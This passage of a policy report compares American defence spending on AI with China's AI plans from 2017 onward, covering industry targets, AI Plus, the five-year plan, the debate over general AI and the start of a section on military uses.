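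The ordinary spending bills would provide far less. The House Appropriations Committee proposed $1 billion for DAWG, the same amount the Pentagon had put in its ordinary budget. Senators proposed an additional $3 billion, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*. If that comes on top of the first billion, the group would get about 7% of the total the Pentagon wanted, but still nearly 18 times its 2026 budget.

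The senators objected more to the funding method than to drones. In the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, they wrote that progress depends on steady annual increases and that "one-time infusions of cash alone" would achieve none. They also complained that the armed forces had been slow to apply the lessons of modern battlefields.

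Congress had not settled the 2027 budget by late November. If it passes a stopgap law instead, programmes that relied on one-time money will be worst off, because the law would continue only the previous year's ordinary funding, according to CSIS's *Tracking FY 2027 Defense Appropriations, Reconciliation, and the Supplemental Request*. The 2025 reconciliation law gave the Pentagon $156.2 billion in one-time money.

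That law is the best guide to which AI uses Congress has funded. It included $250 million for Cyber Command's work on AI, $145 million for AI in one-way attack drones and naval systems, and $200 million for automation and AI to speed up the Pentagon's audits. These amounts are tiny compared with the 2027 request.

### Contracts

In mid-2025 the Pentagon made agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each. In May 2026 it made further agreements to run commercial models on its classified networks. The companies included Google and OpenAI but not Anthropic, which the Pentagon had by then labelled a supply-chain risk.

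Contracts for military software that uses AI are bigger. In May 2025 the Pentagon raised the limit on Palantir's Maven contract to nearly $1.3 billion. In October 2026 the Army awarded the weapons company Anduril up to $1.8 billion over five years to extend NGC2, a new command system, to more units, beginning with I Corps (Lawrence, 2026, *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years*). NGC2 connects the Army's hardware and software through Anduril's Lattice platform so commanders can work from the same data.

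All these figures are ceilings, and the government may spend much less. They still suggest that the Pentagon values a frontier model mainly as one component of a larger system. The firm that connects the model to radios, sensors and weapons is in a stronger position than the firm that supplies it, which can be replaced, as Anthropic's experience shows.

### A new command before the money

Hegseth is going ahead with his drone plans without waiting for Congress to fund them. A four-star officer would lead his Autonomous Warfare Command, whose approved mission includes "winning the cost exchange", or destroying expensive enemy weapons with cheap ones. According to a 30 November memo that Vincent obtained, the Pentagon is to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the command should begin limited operations by 1 October 2027.

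Setting up a command of this kind requires an act of Congress. The officials in charge plan to discuss the command's powers with lawmakers by the end of December. If Congress does not pass a law, they wrote, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

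## What did China's 2017 plan say AI leadership was for?

China's 2017 plan names many more uses for AI than the American documents do, and most of them are civilian. In DigiChina's English translation, the State Council opens the plan with the reasons China needs AI: first international competition, then economic growth, then public services and social order.

### The case for AI

The State Council wrote that the main developed countries were treating AI as a major strategy for raising their competitiveness and protecting their security. It said China's position had become "more complex", so the country had to seize the initiative while the technology was entering a new stage. Like Biden's warning in NSM-25 about losing ground, the passage is mostly about the danger of letting others take the lead. It does not name a rival or a military use.

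By 2017, Chinese officials had begun to call the end of very fast growth a "new normal". The State Council hoped AI would create new industries, make old ones more productive and start a cycle of growth lasting a decade or more.

The plan's third reason starts with China's ageing population and pressure on its environment. AI was to make services such as schooling, medicine and elder care more precise, and to help the government foresee trouble and keep order.

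The State Council then warned that AI might change employment, invade privacy and challenge international norms. The Chinese text, the State Council's *新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017), also lists an impact on law and social ethics, which DigiChina's translation renders as "legal and social theories".

The plan's opening case contains little about national defence beyond general references to security. A little later, the State Council made the "deep integration of AI with the economy, society and national defense" the plan's central theme.

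### Three steps to 2030

| By | Technology | Core AI industry, yuan | Related industries, yuan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Level with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion | Over 1 trillion |
| 2025 | Some technologies and applications lead the world | Over 400 billion | Over 5 trillion |
| 2030 | Theory, technology and applications lead the world overall | Over 1 trillion | Over 10 trillion |

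The State Council did not define "core" or "related" industries, which later made the money targets hard to check. The plan also called for ethical norms in some areas by 2020, the beginnings of a legal system for AI and the ability to assess AI safety by 2025, and a fuller set of laws by 2030.

A three-year plan from 2016, *“互联网+”人工智能三年行动实施方案*, had already set 2018 as the date for China to catch up in AI. CSET's translation, *“Internet+” Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*, lists smart homes, self-driving cars, security, wearable devices and robots among the uses for AI. The State Council's 2017 plan moved the date for catching up to 2020 and covered a much wider range of uses.

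### First in the world, or one of the leaders?

The best-known line of the plan, that China would be "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030, is less clear in Chinese. Chinese has no articles, and *zhuyao*, the word translated as "primary", can also mean "major". The State Council used the same word near the start of the plan for the world's "major developed countries". The 2030 goal could therefore mean "a major world centre for AI innovation", which would allow for more than one.

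*China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), the analysis the translators published with their translation, is also inconsistent, using "primary" in one place and "premier" in another. Two days after the plan came out, the vice minister of science, Wang Zhigang, gave a milder reading, saying it would help make China "a global leader in science and technology", according to Xinhua's *AI development plan shows China's vision* (2017).

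Other phrases suggest a more ambitious aim. China was to occupy the "commanding heights" of AI technology and lead new trends in its development. The government's 2020 call for research proposals under the plan, *科技创新 2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目 2020 年度第一批项目申报指南建议*, describes a two-step strategy of first keeping pace with the leaders and then taking the lead.

The State Council probably wanted China to be ahead by 2030, at least in much of the field. But it did not specify how far ahead or call for other countries to be weak. Nothing in the text resembles Trump's "unquestioned and unchallenged" dominance. Chinese officials may not have felt close to leading even several years later. Meicen Sun, a researcher quoted in MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026), recalled that around 2021 science policymakers mainly wanted not to be "too far behind the US".

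### The uses it lists

The plan has six "focus tasks". Three are about how to develop AI: research and talent, infrastructure, and large state science projects. The other three cover the economy, society and defence, and contain most of the plan's uses for AI.

| Field | What the State Council wanted |
|---|---|
| Manufacturing | Automated factories, networked production lines and remote diagnosis of faults |
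| Farming | Machines that work fields by themselves, and monitoring from space, the air and the ground |
| Logistics and commerce | Automated sorting and storage, and business advice tailored to each customer |
| Finance | Automated customer service and early warnings of financial risk |
| Consumer products | Self-driving cars, service robots, wearable devices and smarter household appliances |
| Education | Teaching assistants and lessons suited to each learner |
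| Medicine | Surgical robots, reading of scans, drug development and monitoring of epidemics |
| Elder care | Health monitors at home and assistants that offer emotional company |
| Government | Systems that help analyse complex social problems, assess policies and respond to emergencies |
| Courts | Help with collecting evidence, analysing cases and reading legal documents |
| Cities and transport | City-wide data platforms and traffic management on land, at sea and at low altitude |
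| Environment | Monitoring of air, water and soil, and forecasts of pollution |
| Public security | Police equipment that analyses video and identifies people by their bodies |
| Defence | Support for command decisions, war games and equipment |

The State Council expected AI to take over much repetitive and dangerous work and to create better jobs. It also planned for workers whom AI would displace. The English version calls for the "smooth transfer of simple and repetitive workers due to AI", while the original Chinese refers more bluntly to people whom AI has made unemployed.

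Very few of these uses depend on leading the world, and the same is true of most civilian uses in the American AI Action Plan. Leadership mattered more for the industrial goals. The State Council wanted Chinese robots to enter foreign markets and Chinese firms to move into the most profitable parts of global production.

In December 2017, the industry ministry issued its own three-year plan, which set exact technical requirements. DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) of that plan gives accuracy targets for 2020, including 96% for Chinese speech recognition and at least 85% for translation between Chinese and English. The plan also required a chip for AI in data centres to perform 128 trillion calculations a second. Unlike most of the State Council's wording, these figures are specific enough to test a product against.

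### The military task

The task on military-civil fusion, the shortest of the six, has five sentences in Chinese and names three military functions: command decisions, *junshi tuiyan* and defence equipment. DigiChina translated *junshi tuiyan* as "military deduction", which is unclear in English. The term covers war games and simulations that work out how a battle might go.

The list ends with a word meaning "and so on", so the State Council did not limit military AI to these three functions. "Defence equipment" could mean a lorry or a missile. The passage does not mention an enemy, a type of weapon or how much control people should keep. Hegseth's 2026 strategy for the Pentagon gives far more detail about fighting and openly refers to AI in the "kill chain".

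Most of the task is about moving technology between institutions. Universities, companies and arms makers were to set up regular channels of communication. Civilian researchers were to join major defence projects, and defence laboratories were to pass useful results to civilian industry.

In the Chinese text, the State Council told officials to plan research on AI's basic theory and key technologies with military and civilian sharing in mind. The English translation of that sentence mentions the research but not the sharing, so readers could miss that the armed forces were meant to benefit from the civilian research programme from the start.

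"Swarm intelligence" can mislead in the opposite direction. It appears throughout the English text and suggests groups of drones, but the State Council mostly used the Chinese term to mean large numbers of people sharing knowledge and solving problems over the internet. Elsewhere, the translators translated it as "group", "crowd" or "collective" intelligence.

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, had a role in carrying out the plan. Three PLA bodies sat in the office that coordinated it, according to Triolo and Goodrich's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018). The plan's 27-member advisory committee included a PLA specialist in military-civil cooperation, a researcher from the National University of Defense Technology and an expert in defence electronics. Elsa Kania, one of the plan's translators, expected the PLA to use the results to prepare for "intelligentized"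 warfare, in which AI shapes sensing, command and weapons. She added in Creemers and colleagues' analysis that adapting civilian breakthroughs would "not necessarily be straightforward".

### Sensing what the public thinks

In its opening case for AI, the State Council wrote that AI could forecast threats to infrastructure and public safety and "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner", allowing the government to act early. It said this would play an "irreplaceable role" in maintaining social stability, and did not describe any economic or military use as irreplaceable. In Chinese official language, "social stability" covers protest as well as crime.

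The sentence does not specify whose psychology the government would study or how. The "group" could be a crowd at a railway station, the residents of a troubled region or the whole population. The focus tasks do not include building a system for reading the public's mood. The closest item is the decision-making software for government, meant to help officials analyse social problems and warn of risks.

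Other officials had similar ideas, which suggests that this one was more than a drafter's enthusiasm. In September 2017, two months after the plan came out, the country's law enforcement chief, Meng Jianzhu, stressed the use of AI to predict and warn of threats to social stability. Triolo and Goodrich, who report the speech, wrote that the police were already installing face recognition nationwide. According to Creemers and colleagues, the authorities were using it to find dissidents as well as criminals, and had begun trying to predict crimes from people's behaviour.

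The plan's task on public security calls for a system of "monitoring and early warning and control", and for equipment that combines sensors, video analysis and biometric identification, which recognises people by their faces or other physical features. The stated purposes are fighting terrorism, investigating new kinds of crime and what officials call comprehensive social governance. About two-fifths of the passage is about food safety and natural disasters, so not all of the monitoring is of people.

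The industry ministry's three-year plan called for the cameras' face recognition to detect more than 97% of faces in complex moving scenes by 2020 and to identify more than 90% correctly. It was also supposed to support "recognition of facial features in different regions", according to DigiChina's translation. The ministry did not explain this phrase, which could mean making the technology work equally well for everyone or telling ethnic groups apart.

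The State Council also wanted to combine AI with blockchain, a technology for keeping shared records, in a new "social credit system". It presented this as a way to reduce the cost and risk of dealing with other people.

Elsewhere in the plan, the State Council promised privacy rules and tougher penalties for misusing data. The penalties appear in a passage about industry, and the State Council set no specific limits on the police. In the American framework of 2024, Biden barred security agencies from detecting a person's emotional state, with some exceptions, whereas the State Council listed detecting psychological change among AI's benefits.

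### How much space each purpose gets

The length of the plan's text on each use of AI is one measure of its priorities. The three tasks that describe uses contain roughly 2,830 Chinese characters on the economy (55%), 2,070 on society (40%) and 280 on military-civil fusion (5%). This count leaves out the tasks on research, infrastructure and science projects because they serve all three purposes. The public security passage in the society task is about as long as the entire military-civil fusion task.

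Length is an imperfect measure of importance, partly because governments keep their war plans secret. Drones and better sensors also have military uses, whichever section of the plan mentions them, and the armed forces were to share in the basic research. The count does show how the State Council presented AI to the ministries and provinces that received the plan, few of which had anything to do with weapons.

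Rogier Creemers, another of the translators, reached a similar view by reading the text. He warned against treating the plan as "a Chinese ploy for world domination" and thought its drafters were mainly concerned with China's own problems, such as the cost of health care in an ageing country. He wrote in an analysis with colleagues that modernising the armed forces was one goal among several.

### Did China meet the 2020 and 2025 targets?

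Official figures conflict on whether China met its 2020 target of 150 billion yuan for the core AI industry. A vice minister of industry put the total at 51 billion yuan at the end of 2019, according to Xinhua's *Scale of China's core AI industry hit 51b yuan in 2019* (2020). By that count, the industry would have had to triple in a year to reach the target, so China very probably missed it. But CAICT, a research institute under the same ministry, estimated China's AI industry at 303.1 billion yuan in 2020, up 15.1% in a year, as Xinhua reported. That implies about 263 billion yuan for 2019, which is five times the vice minister's figure and already above the target.

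Officials had no such difficulty with the 2025 target. In June 2022 the industry minister announced that the core AI industry had already passed 400 billion yuan, according to Global Times' *Value of China's core AI industry surpasses 400 bln yuan* (2022). A nearly eightfold rise from 51 billion in two and a half years is hard to believe, so the ministry had probably begun counting more kinds of business.

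In Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026), a later minister put the core AI industry at more than 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025. This is three times the target for that year and already exceeds the 2030 target. A ministry official was still using the same round figure in December 2026, according to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry tops 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026).

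The size of the industry depends heavily on what counts as AI. According to China Daily (2026), CAICT attributes 55% of the 2025 total to applications and 38% to foundations such as computing infrastructure, leaving about 7% for models and the software frameworks used to build them. CCID, another research institute, uses a far broader definition and has valued the core industry at 4.77 trillion yuan, according to Invest in China's *China's AI core industry to hit 12.6t yuan by 2030*.

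Even figures that seem to measure the same thing differ. *Beijing Developed into “Top AI City”* (Beijing Municipal Government, 2025) claims that the city had nearly 350 billion yuan of core AI business in 2024, half the national total, which would make that total about 700 billion. CAICT's estimate of 40% growth in 2025 implies a 2024 total of roughly 860 billion.

China's chief economic planner said in March 2026 that AI-related industries would exceed 10 trillion yuan by 2030, according to Xinhua's *China's AI-related industries to top 10t yuan by 2030* (2026). That target has not changed since the State Council set it in 2017, even though the core AI industry is officially five years ahead of schedule.

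China seems to have met the looser aim of leading in some technologies by 2025. Its developers had the most downloads of open AI models that year, according to both the industry minister and Rhodium Group, although the models trailed the best American ones. The minister also said that more than 30% of manufacturers with annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan were using AI, but this figure doesn't show how many use it for anything important.

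### Did the plan lead or follow?

The translators disagreed in 2017 about how much difference the plan would make. Creemers thought it lacked the single clear objective of the American Moon landing. To him it looked more like a wish list, with little on how to achieve its goals except by spending money, and he thought some phrases were there only "to soothe ruffled feathers" in the bureaucracy. He still expected the government to put real resources into it. Kania was more impressed by the detailed agenda and the money behind it, and thought China might overtake the United States.

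In their part of Creemers and colleagues' analysis, Paul Triolo and Graham Webster considered who would gain from the plan. They wrote that the Ministry of Science and Technology, whose influence was fading, had clearly driven it. The plan tied AI to almost every other state science programme and put the office in charge of implementation inside that ministry. Triolo and Webster expected Chinese companies to be among the world leaders in several AI applications by 2030, but not necessarily because of the plan. The companies already had the data and could pay for the best researchers.

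The plan's first seven months supported the view that business was leading. In November 2017 the government named four companies to an AI "national team" and gave each a field: self-driving cars for Baidu, smart cities for Alibaba, medical imaging for Tencent and speech for iFlytek. Triolo and Goodrich noted that none of these initiatives were new, "yet officials in Beijing appear keen to take credit for them". The science ministry's programme for digital medical equipment had a little over $100 million for AI devices, while Baidu alone had announced $1.5 billion over three years for its self-driving project. The government did not publish its total spending on AI research, but Triolo and Goodrich thought it very likely that companies spent more.

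By early 2018 Shanghai, Tianjin and several provinces had published AI plans or initial policies, and a development zone in Wuhan had set aside 200 million yuan a year to recruit talent and support innovation. Many local governments were building on existing industries. In May 2018 the Jiangsu Economic and Information Technology Commission's *江苏省新一代人工智能产业发展实施意见* announced that the province would carry out the national plan, and repeated the State Council's phrase about a first-mover advantage. It also described AI clusters that already existed in Nanjing, Suzhou and Changzhou. The national plan gave local officials a reason to spend more on these industries and a way to show loyalty to Beijing.

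The central government had much more control over universities. The State Council had asked for AI institutes, new degree courses and more places for graduate students. In April 2018 the Ministry of Education's *高等学校人工智能创新行动计划* (2018) passed the plan's aims on to every province and to the universities under the ministry's control, and copied the State Council's opening sentence word for word. Companies could not have created these degrees on their own, so the plan probably made more difference in universities than in self-driving cars.

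The State Council also got the large science project it had ordered. The 2020 call for proposals sets demanding goals, such as a new kind of neural network that needs a fraction of the labelled data existing ones use. The project is better evidence of direction from above than the national team is, because researchers had to meet the state's specifications to get funding.

Advanced chips were a harder test, since China was far behind and private firms had not closed the gap. Triolo and Goodrich found no serious effort in early 2018 to catch up in the main types of processor used for AI. Instead, the state was investing more than $40 billion in memory chips and chip factories, and hoping new designs would let China bypass the foreign lead. In December 2026, according to Xinhua, the industry ministry was still promising breakthroughs in high-end chips and basic algorithms, both of which the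 State Council had listed among China's weaknesses in 2017.

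## How have China's later plans changed the economic aim?

The State Council's 2017 plan set targets for how advanced Chinese AI should be and how much the industry should earn. The targets in recent plans, including the headline ones in the council's 2025 plan, AI Plus, are mostly for how widely China uses the technology. Chinese leaders still want to lead in AI, and Xi Jinping now says so more bluntly than he did in 2018.

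### What Xi asked the Politburo for

The Politburo, the two dozen or so officials at the top of the Communist Party, regularly meets to hear a lecture from an expert and a speech by Xi. The published summaries help lower officials understand what matters. Two of these study sessions, on 31 October 2018 and 25 April 2025, were about AI. The table draws on DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Calls for ‘Healthy Development’ of AI* (2018) and Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025).

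| Subject | October 2018 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reliance | Keep core AI technologies "firmly grasped in our own hands" | Build an "autonomously controllable" system of AI hardware and basic software |
| Chips | Not named | Concentrate on mastering high-end chips |
| Application | Combine AI with farming, industry and services, and with schools, health care and policing | Be "strongly oriented toward applications", with companies leading innovation |
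| China's position | In the "front ranks" of AI theory, holding the high ground in core technologies | "Win superiority in the field of AI" |

Xi already called for wide use of AI in 2018, when he named China's data and huge market as its advantages. The row on chips shows the clearest change. The United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China between the two sessions, and in 2025 Xi told officials to "face disparities head-on", an admission that China was still behind.

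"Superiority" is also a stronger word than any in the 2018 summary, where Xi spoke of gaining "the initiative" in global competition. He said this would take breakthroughs in basic theory, methods and tools, so he still wanted China to lead in the technology itself.

### AI Plus: six fields and two percentages

Four months later, the State Council sent every province and ministry *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025). The science ministry had led the 2017 plan, but the State Council put the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the main economic planning body, in charge of coordinating AI Plus. An economic planning body is a better fit for a policy about using AI than for one about inventing it.

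| Field | Examples of what the State Council wants |
|---|---|
| Science and technology | AI models built for research, and faster conversion of results into products |
| Industry | AI in design, testing, production and services; crop breeding and farm robots |
| Consumption | AI phones, connected cars and household robots; assistants and companionship apps |
| Public wellbeing | Virtual teachers, help with diagnosis, care for old people, and AI in dangerous or hard-to-fill jobs |
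| Governance | Public services that anticipate needs, disaster warnings, public security and pollution monitoring |
| Global cooperation | Open-source technology, help for developing countries and international rules |

Most of these uses were also in the 2017 plan, and the United States Studies Centre in Sydney describes AI Plus as a continuation of it. Consumption is more prominent now. One likely reason is China's weak domestic demand, which the government later acknowledged in its five-year plan. New kinds of phones and household robots could increase consumer spending.

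The State Council set three dates:

- By 2027, AI should be broadly and deeply integrated with the six fields, and the "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents should exceed 70%.
- By 2030, their "adoption rate" should exceed 90%, and the "intelligent economy" should be a major source of growth.
- By 2035, China should have fully entered a new stage of "intelligent economy and smart society".

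Unlike the 2017 plan, AI Plus has no target in yuan for the size of the AI industry. Its adoption percentages are less exact than they look, because the State Council did not say whether they are percentages of people, households, companies or devices sold. It gave examples of smart devices, including cars, computers and wearables, but did not define an agent or say how much use counts as adoption.

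Whether China meets the target could depend on how it is measured. If owning a phone with an AI assistant is enough, people will meet much of the target by replacing old phones. The target is extremely ambitious if 90% of companies must have agents doing real work. The Star's *China’s five-year plan emphasises ‘orderly’ AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026) describes the target more broadly, as integrating AI into 90% of China's economy. The text of AI Plus does not support that reading, since its percentages apply only to devices and agents.

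The State Council was more specific about how to get people to use AI. It called for national "pilot bases" where companies can test AI before using it widely, and for rules that allow for failed experiments. It wanted more government purchasing and long-term investment, and encouraged universities to give students credit for contributing to open-source projects. It also told officials to use AI to assess risks to employment and to steer innovation towards fields that create jobs.

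AI Plus also covers the supply of technology, including AI chips, their software and very large computing clusters. A later manufacturing policy, translated by CSET, combines supply and use. It calls for industry to make deep use of three to five general-purpose large models, alongside specialised models for every sector.

### What the five-year plan added

China's legislature approved the 15th Five-Year Plan in March 2026. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a collection of expert comments, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counted 52 mentions of AI in the plan, up from six in the 2021 plan. But Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) calls the plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued". Both descriptions can be true because the drafters included AI almost everywhere in the plan but promised little that would sound dramatic in Silicon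 Valley.

EUCLERA's English version of the *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)* includes an instruction to "seize strategic advantages in AI industrial applications", so the advantage over others is meant to come from using AI in industry. For science and technology in general, the plan's goal is a "leading or co-leading position globally in more fields", which leaves room for other leaders.

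Its AI chapters repeat the six fields of AI Plus but not the 70% and 90% targets. AI is also not among the plan's 20 headline indicators. The closest indicator is the core digital industries' share of the economy, which should rise from 10.5% to 12.5% by 2030. Another is that output per worker should grow faster than the economy. This is close to the test of success that MERICS recommended, but many things besides AI affect output per worker. Both indicators are "anticipatory", a weaker category than "binding".

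The plan's language on chips is much more urgent. It calls for "unconventional measures" to achieve "decisive breakthroughs" in integrated circuits and other core technologies, and for high-performance AI chips. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China thinks the state can do little more to speed up chip engineering, so it is trying to get more out of the chips it has. The plan would link data centres into a national network, restrain wasteful local building and move organisations to shared cloud computing. Schaefer notes that only about 28% of Chinese organisations' computing is in the cloud, compared with roughly 60% in the United States.

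Charles Sun of Yale describes the financial incentives behind these aims. The finance ministry has proposed treating domestic products as 20% cheaper when officials compare bids. Local subsidies have reportedly cut electricity costs by up to half for some data centres that use Chinese AI chips. The developer Zhipu adapted its models to Chinese chips before the plan was final, because public customers increasingly expected it. In Sun's account, the state made compliance the cheapest option rather than ordering any company to build a particular model.

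### From March to December 2026

Later announcements have kept the same aim. The prime minister's annual report in March proposed a "new form of the intelligent economy" for the first time, according to People's Daily's *'AI Plus' shapes a new form of intelligent economy* (2026). On 30 July the Politburo used similar words when it set economic policy for the rest of the year, Jiemian News reported.

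In October the industry ministry issued a software plan with numerical targets. By 2028, more than 20,000 larger software companies should be using AI development platforms, and there should be 100 flagship agent applications, according to ChinaTechNews' *National 'AI Plus Software' Blueprint Promoted as China's State Council Accelerates Integration* (2026).

The government also claims rapid progress. AI's "overall penetration rate" in key industries has passed 80%, according to NDRC data in Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026). The article does not define the rate or list the industries. If the rate measured the same thing as the AI Plus target for 2027, China would already have exceeded that target. The 80% figure is also hard to reconcile with the industry minister's figure of more than 30% for larger manufacturers in 2025. An industry may count as "penetrated"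 once a few of its companies use AI in any part of their business.

More than 30 pilot bases are a more concrete result. In Jinan, the company Inspur Yunzhou is building one for AI in industrial software, such as programs for designing products and controlling production, and plans 20 demonstration projects there. The NDRC intends to prioritize mining, work at heights and disaster response, where AI could keep people out of danger.

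Yang Chao, a researcher at the State Council's think tank, was more cautious in China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026). He said the main obstacles in manufacturing were the need for very reliable systems and good data, the differences between production lines, and the high cost of AI projects, rather than the quality of large models. He expected AI's short-term contribution to growth to depend on investment in computing infrastructure. If he is right, the first economic gains will come from building data centres, before most factories have learned to use AI.

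### The case for spreading over inventing

The best-known argument for putting adoption first comes from Jeffrey Ding, an American political scientist and the author of *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). It concerns general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, which can improve almost every industry. In outline:

1. A general-purpose technology raises productivity only after companies reorganise their work around it and people learn the necessary skills.
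2. This takes decades, during which the original invention usually spreads to other countries.
3. The largest gains therefore go to the country where the most companies put it to good use, whoever invented it.
4. Faster growth over those decades eventually gives that country more power.

Ding uses the Soviet Union to warn against judging a country by its best laboratories. His article *Explaining China’s Diffusion Deficit* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2024) quotes a 1969 CIA assessment, which found that no major branch of Soviet industry used technology that was, on average, "on a par" with that of America or Western Europe. Ding argues that China today has a similar weakness. Its ability to spread technology lags behind its ability to invent, so counts of patents, papers and research spending make it look stronger than it is. In EIG's interview *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy*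 (2024), he described China as a "fast follower" in AI that was not poised to overtake the United States.

Schaefer's cloud figures fit Ding's diagnosis. Ben Murphy of CSET offers further support, observing that a much larger share of research breakthroughs happens in state universities and institutes in China than in the United States, away from the companies that could sell them. But CSET has concluded that China is outpacing the United States in spreading AI through society. These judgments may differ because Ding measured China's general capacity to spread technology, whereas CSET's conclusion was only about AI.

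Scholars have also questioned the theory itself. Daniel Drezner called it "An Apolitical Theory of Great-Power Transitions" in the review collection *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025). Politics affects the second step of the argument, because a country can spread someone else's invention only if it can get hold of it, and Washington has tried to keep the best AI chips out of China. Some advantages, such as the Mythos model's skill at finding software flaws, also arrive too fast for a theory about change over decades.

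### Do the Chinese plans rest on this argument?

China's later plans are compatible with Ding's theory. In AI Plus, the State Council measures adoption, trains workers and tries to reach ordinary companies and villages, as a government following that theory would. The German Marshall Fund's *China’s Next Technology Push* finds that the five-year plan treats AI as a general-purpose technology to spread widely instead of focusing only on the frontier. In July 2026 Xi compared AI with the steam engine, the internet and "widespread access to electricity" (Xi (2026), in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*).

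There is little sign that officials got the idea from Ding, though. Beijing was promoting "Internet Plus" by 2016, and Xi asked for AI in every branch of the economy in 2018, six years before Ding's book came out. The State Council justifies AI Plus in Marxist terms, as a leap in "productive forces" that will transform the "relations of production". Even without a foreign rival, China's shrinking workforce and weak consumer spending would be reason enough to want more automation and new products.

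The Chinese texts also depart from the theory in that officials want both to invent technology and to spread it. Neither AI Plus nor the five-year plan's AI chapters claim that the country that spreads a technology will beat the one that invents it. AI Plus calls for AI to speed up discoveries "from zero to one", and the five-year plan puts AI first in its list of frontier technologies. The emphasis on chips also makes sense, since a country that runs its factories on AI becomes more vulnerable if foreigners can cut off the hardware.

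### Do China's leaders want artificial general intelligence?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all mental work. American officials and companies often describe a race to build it. ChinaTalk's *Is China racing to develop AGI?* points out that this assumes China is racing too.

Those who doubt this mostly cite what Beijing emphasises. AEI, an American think tank, argues that Chinese policymakers care far more about large-scale adoption than about AGI, citing the official summary of the April 2025 Politburo session. Kristy Loke makes a similar case in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*. In the DigiChina collection, the writer Johanna Costigan notes that the government's work report for 2026 did not mention AGI. The five-year plan mentioned it only in a phrase about "exploring" paths towards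 it. She thinks officials see AGI as a worthwhile long-term pursuit but do not want companies to chase it at the expense of useful products.

Others reply that official interest in general AI is real and growing. In April 2023 a Politburo meeting declared that "importance should be attached to the development of general artificial intelligence". GovAI's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* says this was the first such mention in a Politburo summary, and reports that the city of Beijing followed with plans to support general AI and large models. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the five-year plan the first important national policy document to mention AGI. A second, less noticed reference in the plan's section on brain science calls for a "brain-inspired general intelligence system", a different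 route from the large language models that American companies favour.

Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* makes the strongest claim about AGI's role. It argues that Chinese officials regard AGI and practical adoption as reinforcing each other, and cites AI Plus as part of the evidence. AI Plus supports research on new model designs, but neither it nor Xi's remarks in the published summary of the April 2025 session contain the term "general AI". "Central" is therefore too strong for the national texts, although it may describe what some officials think.

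Part of the disagreement is about translation. The Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can mean "general-purpose AI", which is how Costigan reads it. That would include a system that handles many tasks without matching a human mind. But Xinhua, China's official news agency, uses the more ambitious translation, "artificial general intelligence", for the same phrase in the draft plan in *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026). The wording alone doesn't show which meaning the drafters intended.

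Chinese companies are less ambiguous. DeepSeek's chief executive has said publicly that he wants to create AGI. *Trump on superintelligence*, a blog post on Chinese views (jacquesthibs, 2026), reports that by November 2026 Zhipu was aiming for a "fully self-training" model. That month the party journal *Qiushi* warned that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI that has its own goals and threatens human survival. The article suggests that party theorists now take very powerful AI seriously, but it does not set out a programme to build it, and some readers took it as only the journal's view.

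The evidence suggests that China's leaders want general AI but have not organised their economic policy around it. They have set deadlines and percentage targets for AI adoption and put a powerful ministry in charge of it, but general AI gets only a few phrases in national plans and support from some local governments. It is hard to tell how much of this is preference, because a government with too few advanced chips has good reason to favour practical uses, whatever it would do with more. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes Chinese developers' choices to constraints on the industry as well as to Beijing's policy. The five-year plan calls only for feasibility studies of "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters, which would help most in a race to AGI.

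## What does China say its armed forces and security services would do with AI?

China's economic plans contain very little about war. In defence documents, the government tells the PLA, China's armed forces, to prepare for wars fought with AI, while in diplomatic papers it asks every country to show restraint with military AI. Readers can check both against the notices in which the PLA invites companies to bid for work.

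### Preparing for "intelligent warfare"

The best-known official Chinese statement about AI in war comes from the State Council Information Office's 2019 defence white paper. *China's National Defense in the New Era* says that the form of war is changing and that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". Foreign analysts usually translate *zhinenghua*, the Chinese word here translated as "intelligent", as "intelligentized", as in the Jamestown Foundation's *The Chinese Military Reforms and Transforms in the "New Era"*.

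Chinese leaders describe the PLA's modernisation as having three stages, according to *China's Military AI Wish List*, a CSET study by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026). Mechanisation introduces advanced machinery, informatisation connects it through networks and data, and intelligentisation adds AI and other new technologies.

The State Council Information Office wrote in a 2019 white paper that the PLA had not finished mechanising and urgently needed to improve its use of information technology. It said the PLA "still lags far behind the world's leading militaries" and risked "technology surprise". The white paper promises to speed up the development of an intelligent military, but it discusses AI mainly as a trend among all the major powers that China must keep up with. It sets only distant, general deadlines of basic modernisation by 2035 and "world-class forces" by the middle of the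 century.

Later texts are more specific about weapons. In his *Report to the 20th National Congress of the Communist Party of China* (2022), which carries far more authority than a white paper, Xi called for "unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities" (quoted in The Diplomat, 2022). The Strategist's *Xi's CCP congress speech indicates a major push towards military intelligentisation* linked this phrase to China's efforts to train drone pilots.

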